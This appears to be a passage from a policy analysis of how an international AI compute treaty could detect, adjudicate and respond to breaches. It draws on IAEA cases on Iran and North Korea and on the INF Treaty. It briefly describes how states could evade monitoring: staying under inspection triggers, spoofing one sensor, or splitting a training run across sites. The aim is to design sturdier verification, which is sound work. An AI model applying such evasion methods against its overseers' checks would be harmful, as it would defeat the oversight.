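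Investigators who rely on what the two sides send them may not be able to reach a finding. In May 2024 the convention's staff called Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated" (The Kyiv Independent).

### Who decides that there has been a breach

After an inspection, technical staff report what they found and how much access they had. Governments then decide whether the findings amount to a breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state can take part in that review and have its own assessment sent to every member, but it cannot appeal to a judge as a company can.

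The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) shows where the technical part ends. In this resolution, the agency's board of 35 governments first noted its director general's conclusions that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three sites, and that these had been part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had given no credible explanation, so the agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden from inspectors.

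The board then judged for itself that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. According to UN News (2025), 19 members voted for the resolution, three voted against and 11 abstained.

The board had made a similar distinction over North Korea. In early 1993 the agency's measurements of plutonium did not match North Korea's declaration, and the United States showed the board satellite images of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused a special inspection of them. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance and decided to report it to the Security Council, according to the IAEA. Seven months later, Hans Blix told the UN General Assembly that the agency, which could not rule out that North Korea was diverting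 material for weapons, "has not asserted" that it was (Los Angeles Times (1993)).

An AI agreement would also benefit from treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. If a host refused to explain its extra electricity use, the verifier would not have to prove what the chips had computed. The risk is that a host might refuse for unrelated reasons, as in Iraq, where officials obstructed inspectors largely to protect other secrets. The rules should therefore allow managed access, and treat a refusal as a breach only if the host rejects every reasonable alternative.

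The main reason to separate the technical judgement from the political one is to maintain trust. Inspectors need to return to the country, and its government is less likely to admit them if they also decide how to punish it. Governments that disagree about sanctions may still accept the same measurements. Engineers are also poorly placed to judge whether announcing a breach could start a war.

Separation also lets governments ignore clear evidence or find a breach for unrelated reasons. Both sides in the Iranian dispute have claimed that the technical findings support them. Iran's ambassador said the agency had reaffirmed in its report that there was no evidence of non-compliance or diversion, and he called the resolution "legally flawed" (Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi*). The board could point to the same agency's conclusions about the three sites.

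Facts would be harder to separate from judgement in AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that chemical inspectors can ask whether a substance is present, whereas AI inspectors may have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. AI inspectors would also need rare expertise. According to the article, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

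A compute limit makes it easier to separate technical findings from political decisions. Technical staff could report that a run had used 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a limit of 10²⁵, state their margin of error and send the report to every member. Governments would still choose the response, but any that denied the breach would have to dispute the number publicly. This would not work for research bans or rules on dangerous capabilities, because technical staff would be making much of the political judgement.

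### Fifteen months from finding to referral

After the board's vote on 12 June 2025, Iran's atomic energy body reportedly announced plans for a new enrichment plant. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States bombed some later that month. The finding did not necessarily cause the Israeli attack, since rumours of an attack were circulating before the vote.

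Iran responded to the strikes with a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met (IAEA (2025)). Iran and the IAEA later agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. In November the IAEA's board passed another resolution, and Iran cancelled the agreement (Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). By June 2026, inspectors had been unable for a year to check previously declared material, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

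The board had put off reporting the 2025 finding to the Security Council while it supported talks between the United States and Iran, and voted to report it only on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the referral and each has a veto. In a joint statement with Iran, they said the referral "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Iran says it cannot give inspectors safe access to sites that its enemies have bombed, and its president has offered verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

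An earlier referral, in 2006, led to a series of sanctions resolutions. The agency followed much the same procedure then, but the permanent members were willing to act together. The board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003 for what the agency's head called "chronic non-compliance" (PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003)), but the Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

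Referral to the Security Council might therefore work against a smaller state without a patron, but not against the United States or China, which could veto any action against themselves. The delay would also matter, because in 15 months, the time between the finding on Iran and the referral, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete about 15 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, one after another.

### The INF Treaty, from accusation to withdrawal

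Two rivals without an international inspectorate can take even longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* traces how the United States came to accuse Russia of testing a banned missile. American officials noticed worrying activity as early as 2008 and raised it with Russia in 2013. They made the accusation public in July 2014 without giving evidence or identifying the missile, and released its Russian name, 9M729, only in late 2017.

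Russia denied the missile existed until the United States named it, then said it complied with the treaty. At a meeting of the treaty's commission that December, the Americans reportedly gave the missile's serial number and the date and place of a launch. Russia replied that the tests were legal and accused the United States of basing launchers in Europe that could fire banned missiles, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

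The legal argument depended on how Russia had tested the missile. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. The US director of national intelligence said in 2018 that Russia had first flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Either test might look legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. A state could similarly train one model at two sites and stay below the limit at each, so an AI verifier would need to combine the records from both sites before judging whether the state had complied.

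By 2019 the United States had raised the matter more than thirty times and taken part in six meetings of technical experts, according to an American statement in The Moscow Times (2019). The treaty no longer provided for inspections, and in December 2018 Russia said it would not let Americans inspect the missile (Reuters, *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile*, 2018). In January 2019 Russia reportedly offered to display the missile and show its range if the United States would show the limits of its launchers in Romania, but the Americans insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and journalists, who could not tell the missile's range from it.

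Both countries suspended their participation on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, because the commission consisted of the parties themselves. Secrecy made things worse. The United States had reason to protect its sources, but for three years it asked the public to believe its accusation without naming the missile.

Under an AI agreement, an accuser could show evidence from jointly owned sensors without exposing a spy. Intelligence would still be necessary for undeclared sites. A small panel of experts acceptable to both sides could examine secret evidence and report only whether it justified an inspection. The accuser would have to trust the panel with its sources, so it might share only part of what it knew.

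### Inspections without an accuser

In June 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre published a proposal for inspections that would not require one government to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same database of arms control agreements as Chennery and colleagues, suggest a new AI treaty organisation with a monitoring network. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any information operators volunteered. Certain anomalies in the compute data would automatically trigger an inspection.

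The proposal addresses a real weakness, since a suspected state's patron can discourage others from accusing it, but diplomatic pressure doesn't change power meter readings. A state might also find it easier to admit inspectors if nobody had accused it of cheating. The proposal does not settle how sensitive the triggers should be, and most of the objections depend on that.

False alarms could overwhelm the inspectors if every alarm led to a visit. Suppose a country has 200 declared sites and the network assesses each once a month, for a total of 2,400 assessments a year. If 1 per cent of them raised a false alarm, inspectors would make 24 unnecessary visits a year. The MIRI-related draft allows only 20 challenge inspections per country per year unless its council changes the limit. It would be better for an alarm to trigger an automatic request for clarification first. If operators could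 quickly explain nine out of ten false alarms, two or three unnecessary inspections a year would remain.

States may also object that they never consented to a particular inspection. Supporters can reply that a state consents when it joins, as it does to routine nuclear inspections. But the host still controls access to its sites, and it can refuse an inspection triggered by an algorithm just as it can refuse one requested by another state. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, is a discouraging precedent. Its monitoring network, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues take as one of their models, detects explosions automatically, but an inspection still requires a request from a state and approval from 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

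The third objection is that states could game the triggers for inspection. A violator that knew the trigger level could stay just below it, or set off false alarms until inspectors stopped taking them seriously. A rival could also hack a meter to get inspectors into a sensitive site. If an alarm required two independent sensors to agree, a rival would have to hack both, but a violator could prevent the alarm by fooling only one. Random inspections would help against a state that stayed below the trigger level. If every site had a 5 per cent chance of inspection each month, a site that cheated for a year would have a 46 per cent chance of being inspected at least once.

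These replies make automatic triggers a reasonable choice for declared sites, where the verifier has good data and the operator can explain an anomaly quickly. The case for them is weaker at undeclared sites, where the data would come mostly from electricity companies and customs offices that the host government could control. Even a successful trigger would only start an inspection, and a patron could still protect the violator when governments voted on the inspectors' report.

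### Responses and the risk of escalation

Once governments agree that a breach has occurred, they can respond in several ways.

| Response | What it could achieve | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective measures, such as deleting a model, handing over chips or accepting more monitoring | Restores compliance, if the violator cooperates | Low |
| Suspending the violator's voting rights | Signals disapproval and is easy to reverse | Low |
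| Cutting off new chips | Slows later violations, but the violator keeps the chips it has | Moderate: it may build a secret supply |
| Suspending one's own duties | Prevents the violator from gaining a one-sided advantage | High: it can restart the race |
| Economic sanctions | Raise the cost of continuing | Moderate to high: the violator may retaliate or leave |
| Sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes | Might stop a project physically | Very high, especially against a nuclear power |

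Corrective measures are the natural first response to a breach, especially if a company caused it and the company's government wants to fix it. One such measure is deleting the model, but nobody can confirm that a state has deleted every copy. Handing over chips is easier to check and limits what the state can train next, though the state could still run a secret copy of the model on its remaining chips.

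A chip cut-off would work best on a country that imports its chips. Against China it would add little to existing export controls, and against the United States the other parties would have to persuade American companies or their foreign suppliers to take part. It would also take effect slowly compared with a month-long training run.

A state can suspend its own duties without anyone else's agreement, which makes the threat to do so believable. States could limit the damage by agreeing in advance on a proportionate suspension. For example, if one state trained a model with three times the permitted compute, the other could have the right to one monitored run of the same size. That would remove the violator's advantage without ending the agreement, but there would then be two dangerous models. This remedy suits an agreement meant to preserve a balance of power much better than one meant to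 keep anyone from building such models.

The MIRI-related draft goes much further. If its council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters and military attacks on AI hardware. A member could also take Protective Actions on its own if it had credible evidence that any state, member or not, was developing superintelligence or about to start.

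Under the draft, Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker has to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the threat as a pretext to annex territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews it afterwards.

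The argument for these powers is that no later penalty could undo the creation of a superintelligence that killed everyone. For someone who accepts that premise, the threat of sanctions is far too weak. But the accuser decides whether its own evidence is credible, and the council reviews that decision only after the attack. A promise not to retaliate does not bind states outside the treaty, and a nuclear power might break its promise after losing a data centre to a missile. Strikes can destroy evidence as well as hardware, as inspectors have found in Iran. If a treaty includes such powers at all, it should at least require outside experts to examine the evidence before an attack.

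A state that expects punishment may leave the treaty first. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect (WISE International). The notice period gave diplomats three months to talk, although North Korea left ten years later. The MIRI-related draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The draft relies on the threat of Protective Actions to enforce this, because a government that leaves to build advanced AI would otherwise have no reason to comply.

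### Changing the rules in time

A procedure can also fail because the rule it enforces is out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Amending a treaty usually takes years, because governments must negotiate the change and then get it approved at home.

Requiring consensus makes updates even harder. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, needs every member's agreement to change its lists. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used this requirement to obstruct updates since its invasion of Ukraine, so other members have imposed new controls outside the arrangement.

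Agreements usually state their purpose in the treaty and put the numbers in technical rules that are easier to change. In the MIRI-related draft, the council can change compute limits and definitions by majority vote if its members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. Changes to the treaty's basic purposes need every member's acceptance, but if the council recommends such an amendment, it passes unless a member objects within 90 days.

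The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows that states will sometimes accept binding changes they voted against. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits normally bind all members six months later. An AI agreement could similarly require a majority of the states with many chips and a majority of the rest. But because there are only two leading AI powers, each would probably want a veto.

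A schedule agreed at the start would avoid a vote each time the limit is lowered. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, the limit would have to fall by about 8.7 per cent a month to keep pace. The treaty could make this reduction automatic unless a majority voted to pause it. A state that wanted to keep the old limit would then have to win a vote instead of blocking one. The rate could turn out to be wrong, so technical staff would need to be able to adjust it within a range that governments had approved.

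Every reduction in the limit also makes the agreement harder to verify, because a violation then requires fewer hidden chips. The parties would therefore have to review inspection intervals, trigger levels and the chip count each time, and give inspectors time to adapt before the new limit took effect.
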